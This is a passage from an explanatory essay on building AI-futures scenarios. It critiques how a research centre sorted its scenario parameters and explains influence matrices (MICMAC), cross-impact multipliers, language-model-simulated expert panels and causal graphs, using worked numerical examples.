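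Discontinuous take-off is harder to place. It is certainly upstream of misalignment, which it makes more likely, and the Centre classes it as upstream for that reason. But the take-off begins when AI already does half of AI research, so it is also downstream of whatever got research to that point. It also overlaps with automated AI R&D, a core parameter defined by a threefold speed-up in research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most twice as fast. The take-off would therefore start just below the threefold threshold and end far above it, so every world with a take-off also has automated AI R&D.

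The take-off would be clearer as a state of automated AI R&D, with "no", "yes, gradually" and "yes, within a month" as the possible values. The Centre ruled this out by making every parameter a yes-or-no question. The speed of AI progress is still one of the two axes on which it presents the finished scenarios.

### The three downstream parameters

The case for treating quick uptake as a downstream parameter is convincing, because people use AI more when it can do more, developers struggle to ship products whose guardrails fail, and developers in an arms race may put off commercial products. Uptake was also unlikely to differ much between scenarios. ChatGPT alone had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to the Centre's background evidence, so AI could pass a billion weekly users worldwide even if progress stalled. How deeply companies rely on AI is more uncertain, and a count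 of weekly users does not measure it. In the Plateau scenario, companies take years to build AI into complex processes.

Decisive strategic advantage counts as downstream because superintelligence would probably bring it about. But superintelligence is not one of the published parameters. It appears only in the definition of discontinuous take-off, which the Centre classed as upstream.

An AI system that can undermine nuclear deterrence would come late in the chain, but governments can act much earlier on the belief that one is coming. The expectation of a downstream event can therefore affect an upstream one. The Centre's definition of escalating rivalry already includes this expectation, since it describes two governments racing for a decisive advantage. In the Centre's Plateau story, talk of an arms race fades once defence analysts conclude that AI will not give either side a decisive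 military edge. In Arms Race, the Chinese president fears that superhuman AI would give the United States an unassailable edge, and moves on Taiwan before either country has it.

Job loss is the most doubtful of the three. The Centre hedges its reason, saying that job loss depends "largely" on how autonomous AI systems are and that automated AI R&D "partially" captures this. Economically useful agents would have been a better parameter to cite, since it is defined in terms of ordinary paid work. AI could replace many office workers without being able to speed up AI research threefold. Something like this happens in the Big AI scenario, where AI makes research only about 50 percent faster than in 2024. In one of its endings, US unemployment still rises, AI gradually replaces software engineers and paralegals, and people protest. The rise may be smaller than the five points in the definition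 of job loss, but it is large enough to matter politically.

Job loss in the stories also depends on labour law, which none of the 22 parameters covers. In Take-off, unemployment jumps in many economies with weak labour protection, and in the more hopeful ending of Diplomacy it rises in similar regions. If labour law makes that much difference, AI capability alone doesn't determine job loss. This is a serious omission for a labour ministry, because labour law is its main policy tool. Job loss is also the outcome such a ministry cares about, so it would treat job loss as the final outcome and ask what causes it. The Government Office for Science gave labour displacement its own axis.

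Job loss can act on other parameters as well. Diplomacy assumes that job losses help to fuel public concern, which pushes governments towards cooperation:

job loss (downstream) → public backlash (upstream) → safety agreement (core)

The Centre's background evidence includes a real example of the first step. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly for protection against AI-generated scripts. They acted on the prospect of losing work, without a five-point rise in unemployment. The scenarios are fiction, so they are not evidence that any link is real. They do show how the Centre's team thought the links worked when writing a whole story, which in several places differs from the team's one-line reasons.

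### Are the nine core parameters independent?

The Centre asked only that the nine be "as mutually independent as possible", which allows some dependence, and there is a lot of it. Four of the nine are core partly because they affect another core parameter. Failed guardrails could change the chances of an arms race or a treaty, a narrow US lead could encourage an arms race, a clear front-runner would have more time for alignment, and open-weight models make it harder for anyone to get far ahead. The Centre gave the same kind of reason for calling public backlash upstream, since backlash makes a treaty more likely. This makes the rule hard to apply to a new parameter, because it is hard to tell whether affecting a core parameter is a reason to call the new one core or upstream.

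Some of the dependence comes from the definitions. If an American company is a year ahead of all its competitors, it is a year ahead of the Chinese ones too, so an American "clear front-runner" rules out a "narrow US lead", though a Chinese one does not. Likewise, AI agents that can triple the speed of AI research can almost certainly manage the routine tasks that make an agent economically useful.

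When the Centre later combined the parameters, it used links of this kind to rule out scenarios. For example, it discarded every scenario with an escalating US–China rivalry but no automated AI R&D, because it judged that AI would not become a high enough security priority without the rapid gains from automated R&D.

The difficulty lies partly in the filter itself, because its two requirements conflict. Parameters in the middle of a causal chain have causes, and often they share them. Dropping a shared cause from the list does not remove its effects. Suppose (with invented numbers) that there is a 25 percent chance of a Taiwan crisis, and that automated AI R&D and an arms race do not affect each other at all:

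| | Chance of automated AI R&D | Chance of an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| No Taiwan crisis | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Taiwan crisis | 20 percent | 80 percent |

Across all futures, the chance of both automated AI R&D and an arms race is 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 17.5 percent. Automated AI R&D arrives in half of all futures, so an arms race occurs in 35 percent of those futures. It occurs in 50 percent of the others. A planner who leaves out Taiwan will see that arms races are more common when research is not automated, and may invent a causal link to explain it. The parameters closest to being independent tend to be far upstream, with few causes on the list, and the Centre's filter removes those parameters.

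How much harm this does depends on how the scenarios are used. The Centre decided not to assign probabilities, so it never multiplied them as if the parameters were independent. For writing stories, dependence mostly means that fewer combinations are plausible, and the team handled this by excluding some combinations. A reader who wanted to add probabilities would first have to account for how the parameters depend on each other.

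### The case for sorting this way

Sorting by judgement is quick, and it reduced 25 parameters to nine, with 512 combinations. Nine were still too many for most readers, so the Centre introduces the finished scenarios with just two variables: whether automated research drives rapid progress, and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these two dimensions aren't precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate. Those positions would be hard to interpret without the longer list of parameters.

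Publishing the reasons was probably the most valuable part. Every objection above depends on a definition or reason that the Centre published. Had it only listed its nine core parameters, nobody outside could have noticed that its definition of information security leaves out foreign governments. The Centre describes its account as a transparent record, not a universally replicable method, and says the approach may not suit other studies.

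The scenarios have been useful for testing policies. For the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, evaluators assessed more than forty policy options for Europe, considering how each would fare in all five scenarios as well as its urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and kept twenty. In a grant report on its *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* project, the Centre says that it has briefed officials from the European Commission and member states, and that their questions informed updates to the scenarios. The Centre's own account is evidence that people use the scenarios, but they might use them even if some of the causal links were wrong.

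Some of this use involved parameters that the sorting had removed from the core. The twenty options include protecting national tax bases against labour displacement by AI and strengthening Europe's position in the semiconductor supply chain. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report drew on some of the project's thinking about AI and labour. The Centre considered job loss and chip supply poor candidates for axes, but they were still useful for finding policies. Planners should therefore record the dropped parameters and the reasons for dropping them, and return to them when the scenarios are finished.

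### Questions for classifying a parameter

The problems in the Centre's list suggest some questions to ask of any parameter, once the planner has fixed the outcome and the decision.

1. Is this parameter itself the outcome, as job loss is for a labour ministry? If so, it goes at the end of the chain.
2. Does the definition already contain another parameter or one of its states? If it does, as with discontinuous take-off, merge the two or rewrite one of them.
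3. Which other parameters on the list would change it, and which would it change? Write down both sets, including effects that come from people expecting something to happen. A parameter that appears in its own chain of effects is part of a loop and has no fixed place upstream or downstream.
4. If the states of the core parameters were known, how much doubt would remain about this one? Little doubt means it is downstream. A lot of doubt means that the core parameters don't settle it, even if they influence it.
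5. Could it affect the outcome by a route that avoids the core parameters? If it could, leaving it out will hide that effect. This is the trouble with dropping Taiwan.
6. Who can change it? If the user of the scenarios can, it is a lever, and belongs among the policies to test.

The narrow definition of information security suits a European interior ministry worried about criminals using AI, since criminals are non-state actors. Information security is not itself the outcome that worries the ministry. It affects other parameters on the list and is affected by them, since poor security would make theft more likely, and an arms race might improve security by prompting governments to help companies protect their models. It isn't downstream, because knowing the nine core parameters would leave plenty of doubt about how well companies guard their models.

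The answer to the fifth question is the main reason for the ministry to keep information security in its scenarios, even though the Centre had good reason to leave it out of a set of scenarios about the whole future of AI. A gang that steals a model can use it without publishing it, so the parameter for open-weight models, which requires that the weights be publicly available, would still be "no". The theft would affect the outcome without changing that core parameter. Information security would also be a lever if the ministry could impose security rules on the companies. Since most of the leading companies are American, it would probably have to persuade the US government.

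Going through the list like this takes time, especially the third question. Each of the Centre's 22 published parameters could act on the other 21, which makes 462 possible arrows, and the Centre mentions a few dozen of them in its stated reasons.

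## Sorting parameters with an influence matrix

In structural analysis, which Godet began developing with Duperrin in 1973, a panel scores how strongly each parameter acts on each of the others. A short calculation called MICMAC then ranks the parameters by influence, including influence that passes through other parameters. The name comes from the French for a cross-impact matrix multiplied to produce a ranking.

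### Filling in the matrix

The panel lists the parameters down the side of a table and along the top. In each cell, it scores how strongly the row parameter influences the column parameter: 3 for strong influence, 2 for average, 1 for weak and 0 for none. The diagonal stays at 0.

Filling in the matrix takes a lot of work. Seventy parameters produce almost 5,000 questions, enough for a seminar of two or three days, and a complete study can take three to six months. Arcade and colleagues recommend at most 80 parameters and at most 12 participants, from a mix of disciplines. In their experience, a satisfactory matrix has about 20 percent of its cells filled.

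The panel scores only direct influence. A disruption in Taiwan would probably delay automated AI R&D, but mainly by slowing compute growth. If compute growth is on the list, the cell for Taiwan's effect on automated R&D therefore gets a 0. A higher score would count the same effect twice, because the matrix multiplication already includes indirect effects. Arcade and colleagues also warn against scoring a link between two parameters that move together only because a third acts on both.

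The matrix below has six parameters. The scores are invented, though most of the links appear in the Centre's reasoning. A "misalignment incident" is a serious accident caused by a misaligned AI system, and a "binding agreement" is an international agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

| Acts on: | Taiwan disruption | Compute growth | Automated AI R&D | US–China rivalry | Misalignment incident | Binding agreement | Influence |
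|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan disruption | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Compute growth | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Automated AI R&D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| US–China rivalry | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Misalignment incident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Binding agreement | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Dependence | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 25 |

A parameter's row sum is its *influence*, and its column sum is its *dependence*. The planner plots each parameter as a point, with dependence along the bottom and influence up the side, and divides the plot into quadrants. The average is a natural place for each dividing line, and here it is about 4.2 for both influence and dependence.

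- High influence and low dependence: determinant variables. Taiwan disruption (5 and 1) and automated AI R&D (5 and 3) are here.
- High influence and high dependence: relay variables. US–China rivalry (6 and 6) is the only one.
- Low influence and high dependence: result variables, here just compute growth (3 and 7).
- Low influence and low dependence: autonomous variables, which have little to do with the rest of the system. A misalignment incident (2 and 4) and a binding agreement (4 and 4) both fall here.

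The last group seems an odd place for a binding agreement, which is hardly isolated from the other five parameters. Its influence and dependence scores are both just below average. If a score of 4 counted as high, the agreement would become a relay variable. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) makes clear in its definition of the method that the analyst has to choose these cut-offs, so a parameter near a cut-off needs to be checked again before it is labelled.

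Labels also vary between authors. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025), which applies MICMAC to organisations' reasons for developing AI ethically, calls the determinant group "independent". That word is easily confused with the Centre's filter of causal independence, which was meant to keep the core parameters from overlapping.

### Counting indirect paths

A parameter with few direct effects can still matter a great deal if it acts on something very influential. To find such cases, the planner multiplies the matrix by itself. If A is the matrix and aᵢⱼ is the score for parameter i acting on parameter j, then each cell of the squared matrix is

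(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ × aₖⱼ

The sum runs over every intermediate parameter k. If all the scores were 0 or 1, the cell would count the two-step paths from i to j. With scores up to 3, each path adds the product of its two scores. For example, Taiwan disruption acts on compute growth with a score of 3, and compute growth acts on automated AI R&D with a score of 3, so that path adds 9. Multiplying by A again gives the three-step paths, and so on.

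The table gives the influence of each parameter, followed by its dependence, for paths of one to four steps.

| Parameter | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan disruption | 5, 1 | 21, 6 | 87, 16 | 352, 94 |
| Compute growth | 3, 7 | 15, 23 | 54, 90 | 198, 360 |
| Automated AI R&D | 5, 3 | 18, 21 | 66, 69 | 298, 270 |
| US–China rivalry | 6, 6 | 21, 16 | 95, 94 | 375, 294 |
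| Misalignment incident | 2, 4 | 8, 15 | 36, 79 | 144, 301 |
| Binding agreement | 4, 4 | 18, 20 | 72, 62 | 298, 346 |

On direct scores, automated AI R&D looks like a driver, with an influence of 5 and a dependence of 3. Over two-step paths it looks more like an effect, with 18 against 21. (Both figures are above the two-step average of 16.8, so strictly it becomes a relay variable, but one that is more dependent than influential.)

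Automated R&D's dependence of 21 comes entirely through compute growth, the only parameter that acts on it directly and the most dependent parameter in the matrix. Three others act on compute growth. The path from Taiwan adds 9, and the paths from rivalry and a binding agreement add 6 each.

Its own effects extend less far. Its strongest effect, scored 3, is on misalignment incidents, which affect only the agreement, and that path adds 6. The paths through rivalry add 12, for a total of 18.

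At four steps, automated R&D is a driver again, by 298 to 270. Rivalry acts on four of the other five parameters, and several of those effects return to it. For example, rivalry increases compute, compute brings automated R&D closer, and automated R&D intensifies rivalry. Longer paths can go around these loops, so the influence of rivalry grows quickly with path length, and automated R&D gains some of that influence because it acts on rivalry.

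A planner who stopped at two steps would therefore draw a wrong, or at least premature, conclusion. Arcade and colleagues report that rankings generally settle once paths of four or five steps are included, and their software stops at nine. Rankings took longer to settle in Duperrin and Godet's study of 51 factors, where 19 factors changed rank between loops of six and seven steps, two between eight and nine, and none between nine and thirteen. The abstract of *stability of cross impact matrices* reports that a stable ranking does not always exist, although more direct links make instability less likely.

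Using only one path length causes another problem, which *Indirect Influences* (Díaz, 2009) demonstrates with a simple chain. Díaz describes MICMAC as raising the matrix to a fixed power, typically the fourth or fifth. A chain from chip supply to compute growth, automated AI R&D and misalignment risk has only three arrows, so it contains no path of four steps. The fourth power of its matrix is therefore all zeros, and by that measure chip supply has no effect on the other parameters. Díaz's own method adds up paths of every length, with a weight that eventually shrinks as paths get longer. With a standard setting, it ranks the parameters in a chain like this one in the order they appear.

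A common variant, described in the *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods*, starts from a yes-or-no "reachability" matrix, which records whether one parameter can affect another, directly or indirectly. It would be no use here because each of the six parameters can affect every other, so all six would have the same influence and dependence. The variant is better suited to systems with few loops.

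Including indirect paths changed the rankings substantially in the original French study, which ranked factors by the number of loops running through them. An accidental nuclear catastrophe rose from 26th place on direct links to 15th, and the difficulty of finding sites for power stations rose from 32nd to 19th. The exhaustion of natural resources fell from 5th to 16th. A revolutionary invention fell from 10th to 29th, and Duperrin and Godet thought this was probably because they had been unable to specify the factor more precisely. They asked how anyone could tell in advance that something unknown would turn out to be essential.

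### What the scores leave out

MICMAC does not record whether an influence is positive or negative. In the matrix above, the effect of Taiwan disruption on compute growth and the effect of compute growth on automated R&D both score 3, although the first is a reduction and the second an increase. Taiwan's influence of 21 therefore does not show whether a crisis there would speed up AI or slow it down.

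Restoring the signs is not enough. A Taiwan crisis would have a direct effect of −3 on compute growth. But it would also intensify rivalry (+2), and rivalry would increase spending on compute (+2), giving the indirect path a score of +4. The total is +1, which would mean that cutting off the main supply of AI chips increases compute growth. This is wrong because governments cannot get more compute by spending more while there are no chips to buy. The effect of rivalry on compute growth depends on chip supply, and a table of pairwise scores cannot record that dependence.

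Duperrin and Godet noted signs in their first matrix, but MICMAC dropped them. They later brought the signs back for a smaller set of factors and short loops. They found 11 four-step loops that reinforced the target of producing 900 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in France in 2000, and 11 that worked against it, mostly through pollution and public protest. A planner can learn much more from these loops than from the target's rank of fifth.

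The scores also don't account for how long each influence takes. In the worked matrix, the strongest four-step path from Taiwan leads through compute growth, automated R&D and a misalignment incident to a binding agreement, and counts for 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54. That path could easily take ten years, which is too long for a scenario for 2030. Duperrin and Godet used loops of thirteen steps for their ranking, but set aside long loops when they wrote their scenarios because the delays made those loops less meaningful.

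Another weakness is that the multiplication treats a strong influence as three times a weak one, although the grades only rank influences as weak, average or strong. If the panel made the same judgements but wrote 4 instead of 3 for "strong", automated AI R&D would have an influence of 408 and a dependence of 416 over four steps, so it would no longer be a driver.

Finally, a matrix records what a panel believes. Arcade and colleagues acknowledge that a group can agree and still be wrong, and that its strongest specialities can bias the result. They also report that about 80 percent of results confirm what the group already thought, which they take as partial validation of the method. This is weak support, because the same people supplied the scores. The other 20 percent is more useful, because a surprising result prompts the panel to find out which scores produced it. In the worked matrix,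 the panel would go back to the score for the effect of compute growth on automated R&D.

### Changing one score

The Centre expects a compute shortage to delay automated AI R&D, but someone who thinks new ideas matter more than computing power might score this link 2 instead of 3. The two-step dependence of automated R&D then falls from 21 to 14, while its influence stays at 18. It is now a driver at two steps, at three (influence 62, dependence 46) and at four (influence 252, dependence 172).

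Changing a different score has the opposite effect. If rivalry's influence on compute growth is scored 3 instead of 2, automated R&D is still a driver at four steps, but its dependence slightly exceeds its influence at five (1,416 against 1,406) and six (6,126 against 5,952).

Repeating this for the twelve cells in the matrix that score above zero gives 21 possible changes, because all twelve can go down by a point and nine can go up by a point without exceeding 3. Lowering the effect of compute growth on automated R&D reverses the two-step result for automated R&D, as does raising the effect of automated R&D on rivalry. Three other changes produce a tie, and the remaining 16 leave automated R&D more dependent than influential. The panel should therefore focus on five scores, especially the first two.

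Other results are much steadier. Taiwan disruption is far more influential than dependent at every path length in the table, and compute growth and misalignment incidents are always more dependent than influential. If the panel's scores are about right, a planner could reasonably conclude from this matrix that Taiwan is upstream and misalignment incidents are downstream. It is fair to conclude that automated AI R&D sits in the middle. The Centre reached the same conclusion without any arithmetic when it made automated R&D a core parameter.

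This check covers only the links that the panel included. The 18 zeros off the diagonal are judgements too, and a missing link can matter more than a score that is off by one.

### A sum over all chains

Instead of choosing a path length, a planner can add up all of them. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, published in July, take the formula for this from economics, where Wassily Leontief used it to work out how extra demand for one industry's products spreads to its suppliers, their suppliers and so on. If W is the matrix of scores and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the sum of all chains is

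I + W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹

Ross and colleagues call the transpose of this matrix the cross-impact multiplier. Their scores run from −3 to +3, so the multiplier keeps the signs, unlike MICMAC.

The sum has a finite value only if longer chains add less and less. With raw scores they usually add more, and in the six-parameter matrix the total roughly quadruples with each extra step. Ross and colleagues therefore scale down all the scores equally until the growth factor, known as the spectral radius, is 0.9. Doing the same to the six-parameter matrix gives automated AI R&D an influence of 10.9 and a dependence of 10.3, which makes it a driver by a small margin. The choice of 0.9 is arbitrary, but Ross and colleagues found that the scenarios in their own data kept the same order for any value from 0.5 to 0.99. The sizes of the results rose sharply towards the upper end of that range.

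Ross and colleagues applied the method to 15 parameters of Germany's energy transition. They took the scores from a cross-impact balance analysis, which tests whether the states in a scenario support one another. That analysis had produced five consistent scenarios, from continued reliance on fossil fuels to net zero, and they calculated the indirect effects separately for each.

In a fossil-fuel scenario, pressure over energy security had the largest total effect on the other parameters. Much of this effect was on European policy alignment, public acceptance and the speed of granting permits. Over a short period, no parameter stood out much, because few indirect effects had built up yet.

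The multiplier also captures feedback, which direct scores cannot show. In three of the five scenarios, sustained pressure over energy security ended up reducing itself, because the changes it caused elsewhere fed back and outweighed the original push. In the two intermediate scenarios, it reinforced itself. A parameter's place in the system can therefore depend on the scenario, and the same is probably true of AI. For example, a safety agreement might calm the rivalry between the United States and China while neither has automated its research, but do little once one of them has.

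To test robustness, Ross and colleagues added random errors to every score 10,000 times, and the general pattern held. But they drew each error independently, so the test does not cover correlated errors, such as those of a panel that overrates every link involving policy.

Ross and colleagues warn against treating such scores as measured effects. Experts can give the direction of each influence and a rough idea of its relative size, but finding out how much one parameter would change if another did takes data. They say that researchers who run a matrix forward in time as a simulation confuse expert scores with measured effects, and they believe their own method avoids this because it has no time steps. That defence only partly holds, since the multiplier still multiplies scores along a chain as if they were effect sizes. They do concede that the scores are ordinal and that their results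 describe the matrix rather than predict what will happen in the world.

The warning matters all the more because no human expert supplied the scores. They came from a language model.

### A panel played by a language model

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five members of an expert panel. Each "expert" covered one area: policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, or the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to be critical, to argue, and not to agree too quickly. For each item, every expert gave a position and reasons, and the panel then had to settle on one answer.

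The simulated panel chose the 15 parameters, defined three states for each, and scored how each state of one parameter affected each state of the others, giving 1,890 scores across 210 ordered pairs of parameters. The panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross converted these ratings into standard deviations, from 0.2 points at the highest confidence to 1.5 at the lowest. The complete transcripts, which also cover later stages such as choosing a scenario and quantifying it, run to more than 250,000 words.

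The practical case for this approach is strong. Ross and Ross say that it produces a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost per run. A small organisation that could never bring 12 specialists together for three days can still fill in a large matrix. The transcripts also show why the panel chose a 2 over a 3 and who disagreed, which human panels rarely record. A planner can repeat the exercise with different experts or different wording and see which scores change.

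However, Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so their study does not show whether the model's scores resemble those of specialists, let alone whether they are right. One model also plays all five characters, so their opinions are not independent. They share the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots, however much they argue. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. This would help a little, but models trained on much of the same text may still make the same mistakes. The confidence levels have the same weakness, since they come from the model whose reliability is in question.

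A simulated panel also doesn't give real stakeholders a say. In a later stage of the study, the model played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and civil society, and had them negotiate over which scenario to prefer. This can bring up objections that a planner had missed, but the real groups haven't agreed to anything. Members of a human panel also learn from the exercise. Arcade and colleagues value the shared vocabulary and understanding that a group builds while arguing over the cells, which people don't gain when they are given a completed matrix.

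Ross and Ross say that the causal language in their storylines is interpretation, and that the workshop does not establish causation. Human panels don't establish it either, but a specialist on chip supply may know of contracts, factories or past shortages that are missing from a model's data, and can answer questions about them.

A planner can reasonably use a simulated panel for a first draft. The planner runs it several times, notes which scores vary and which ones change the ranking, and takes those to human experts. The experts should also score a random sample of the other cells without seeing the model's answers, because a model can give the same wrong score every time. In the six-parameter matrix, the experts would first review the effect of compute growth on automated AI R&D, because changing that score by one point changes whether automated R&D looks like a cause or an effect when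 influence is traced over two steps.

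## Drawing the causal graph

A planner can turn an influence matrix into a graph by drawing each parameter as a point and each cell above zero as an arrow. The six-parameter matrix gives twelve arrows. A panel may score a link highly only because two things tend to happen together, but an arrow should mean more than that. The standard account of what an arrow should mean comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

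### What an arrow means

Fire and smoke occur together, and the statistics fit an arrow from smoke to fire as well as one from fire to smoke. Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell’s Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, points out that intervening reveals the difference, since putting out the fire stops the smoke but clearing the smoke leaves the fire burning. He chooses an arrow's direction by asking which variable responds to the other.

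An arrow from A to B means that if A had been different, the probability of B would have been different, as defined in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. Like a score in the matrix, an arrow represents only direct effects.

In Pearl's account, all the arrows into a parameter belong to one rule, which gives its value from its direct causes and whatever the planner has left out:

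compute growth = f(Taiwan disruption, rivalry, binding agreement, other factors)

The rule can take any form, so it can include the condition that extra spending adds no compute when there are no chips. The signed matrix could not handle this case, and a Taiwan crisis seemed to increase compute growth by intensifying rivalry.

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to common mistakes, explains that researchers draw an arrow if they suspect an effect on at least one individual or can't rule one out. If they omit it, they assume no direct effect on anybody. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, likewise writes that a diagram's substantive assumptions are in its missing links.

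The six-parameter graph omits 18 possible arrows, including one from a misalignment incident to US–China rivalry. By leaving that arrow out, the panel assumes that a serious incident could affect the rivalry only through a binding agreement. Anyone who expects the two governments to blame each other for the incident would need to add the arrow.

Two parameters can also be causally linked without moving together. A Taiwan disruption could lower the risk of misalignment in some ways and raise it in others. If these effects were equal, they would cancel out and the data would show no relationship.

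A planner needs a standard of evidence for drawing arrows, and NASA has written one for its graphs of about 30 risks to astronauts. *Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* (Antonsen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) requires that the effect come after the cause and that the link resemble one already known. An arrow that meets only these two conditions gets the lowest grade of evidence, "speculative". In the simplified graphs NASA draws for meetings, a cause must also have a measurable effect on at least one neighbouring point. A scenario team could do the same, keeping weak and doubtful arrows in its working graph and leaving them out of the version it presents.

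### Seeing an incident and causing one

A *common cause* is a parameter that affects two others. It can make them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

Suppose AI capability is equally likely to be high or low, and that it affects both serious incidents and new regulation. Suppose also that incidents have no effect on regulation. All the numbers are invented, and we would need evidence to know whether real incidents lead to regulation.

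| Capability | Chance of an incident | Chance of new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| Low | 20 percent | 10 percent |

In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds like this, 50 have high capability and 50 have low. Incidents occur in 30 of the high-capability worlds and 10 of the low-capability ones. New regulation follows in 15 of those 30 and 1 of those 10, so regulation occurs in 16 of the 40 worlds with an incident, or 40 percent. Of the 60 worlds without an incident, regulation occurs in 10 of the 20 with high capability and 4 of the 40 with low, which is 14 of 60, or 23 percent.

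Anyone who sees an incident should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of regulation, because the incident is a sign that capability is high. But suppose a saboteur causes an incident in all 100 worlds. Half of the worlds still have low capability, and regulation still occurs in 25 + 5 = 30 of the 100. Likewise, a safety team that prevented every incident would leave the chance of regulation at 30 percent rather than lower it to 23.

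Pearl writes *do* for an intervention:

P(regulation | incident) = 0.40

P(regulation | do(incident)) = 0.30

To work out the second figure, the planner deletes every arrow into the parameter, sets its state by hand and leaves the other rules unchanged. In Pearl's example of a garden sprinkler, somebody who finds it running can infer that the season is probably dry, but somebody who has just turned it on learns nothing about the season. Similarly, a forecast that regulation has a 40 percent chance "if there is an incident" may be correct, but a minister would be wrong to read it as a measure of the incident's effect.

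Planners can rarely cause or prevent incidents to see what happens, but they can sometimes compare like with like. In the example, they would look at high-capability and low-capability worlds separately, then average the results according to how common each level of capability is:

P(regulation | do(incident)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

Holding other parameters fixed isolates the effect of a supposed cause if those parameters block every path that enters the cause through an arrow pointing at it, and if none of them is an effect of that cause. Pearl calls this the *back-door criterion*. The planner doesn't always have to measure the common cause. In the sprinkler example, the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and knowing whether it rained is enough to estimate how much the sprinkler contributes to slippery pavement.

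### Adding a real arrow

Now suppose that an incident really does make regulation more likely, by 20 percentage points at either level of capability.

| Chance of new regulation | Incidents have no effect | Incidents have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing an incident | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| After seeing no incident | 23 percent | 23 percent |
| After causing an incident | 30 percent | 50 percent |
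| After preventing any incident | 30 percent | 30 percent |

Regulation is now about 37 points more common in worlds with an incident, but causing an incident instead of preventing one makes regulation only 20 points more likely. The other 17 points still come from capability. Someone who correctly believed that incidents lead to regulation, but attributed the whole difference to them, would estimate the effect at nearly twice its true size.

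The new arrow also makes the incident a *mediator*, a parameter that carries an effect from one parameter to another. Capability now affects regulation both directly and through incidents. Raising capability from low to high raises the chance of regulation by 48 points, from 14 to 62 percent, and 8 of those points come through incidents. If the planner compared only worlds with the same incidents, the comparison would miss those 8 points. So the planner should hold a common cause fixed but let a mediator vary, unless the question is only about the direct effect.

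A policy often works through a mediator. In NASA's graph of carbon monoxide in a spacecraft, a monitor makes the crew more likely to detect the gas, and detection makes them more likely to put on oxygen masks. No arrow runs directly from the monitor to injury, so a monitor on a spacecraft without masks would not protect the crew in this way. Similarly, safety tests required by law reduce harm only if somebody acts on the results, so the planner should include that step in the graph.

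Two unrelated causes can also appear related when the planner looks only at cases where their common effect occurred. For example, a chip shortage and a data shortage could each stall AI progress without affecting each other. Among scenarios where progress stalled, a data shortage is more likely in those with plentiful chips, because something must have caused the stall. A planner who looked only at these scenarios could mistake this pattern for a causal link.

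### Unrolling a loop

If regulation slows AI development, the example contains *feedback*, meaning that a path of arrows leads from a parameter back to itself:

capability → incidents → regulation → capability

Pearl's methods above apply to a *directed acyclic graph*, which has no such loops. Planners can usually remove a loop by adding dates. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of aspirin and headaches. A headache leads somebody to take aspirin, and the aspirin affects whether they have a headache later. The two form a loop only if "headache" or "aspirin" refers to more than one time.

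Scenario parameters often influence each other in both directions. The repaired definition of an arms race covers spending in any financial year ending between 2027 and 2030. An arms race in 2027 could therefore affect the compute available in 2029, while an arms race in 2030 could result from it. If the graph uses a single point for the whole period, the planner has to draw arrows both ways between the arms race and compute.

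To unroll a loop, the planner chooses a time step, makes a copy of each parameter for each step, and draws every arrow from the cause at one date to the effect at the same date or a later one. Arrows within one step are fine as long as they don't form a loop. The planner also adds an arrow from each copy to the next copy of the same parameter if its state tends to persist, as capability does. One turn of the loop then looks like this:

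capability 2027 → incident 2027 → regulation 2028 → capability 2029 → incident 2029

To continue the example, suppose that capability in 2029 is high with probability 0.9 if it was high in 2027 and 0.3 if it was low, and that regulation in 2028 lowers either figure by 0.2. The chance of an incident at each capability level stays the same. A planner who sees an incident in 2027 should put the chance of another in 2029 at 45 percent, compared with 38 percent after seeing none. But if somebody caused an incident in 2027, the chance of one in 2029 would be 40 percent, slightly lower than the 42 percent if somebody had prevented it. Seeing the first incident is evidence of high capability, which tends to last, but the incident also makes regulation more likely. This result would be hard to state without dates on the variables.

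Unrolling makes the graph much larger. With yearly copies from 2027 to 2030, the six-parameter graph would have 24 points. If every influence took a year and every parameter affected its own next copy, it would have 54 arrows. The planner also has to decide how long each influence takes, which the matrix left out. If the steps are too long, loops reappear within a step, and the planner needs shorter steps.

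NASA takes a simpler approach and bans loops. Its experts must decide which parameter in a loop most likely comes first and place it earlier. Antonsen and colleagues argue that the ban keeps the important steps visible and avoids detail that derails discussion. That is reasonable for a diagram shown at a meeting, but a planner who treated the AI arms race this way might include the effect of rivalry on compute but omit the reverse effect.

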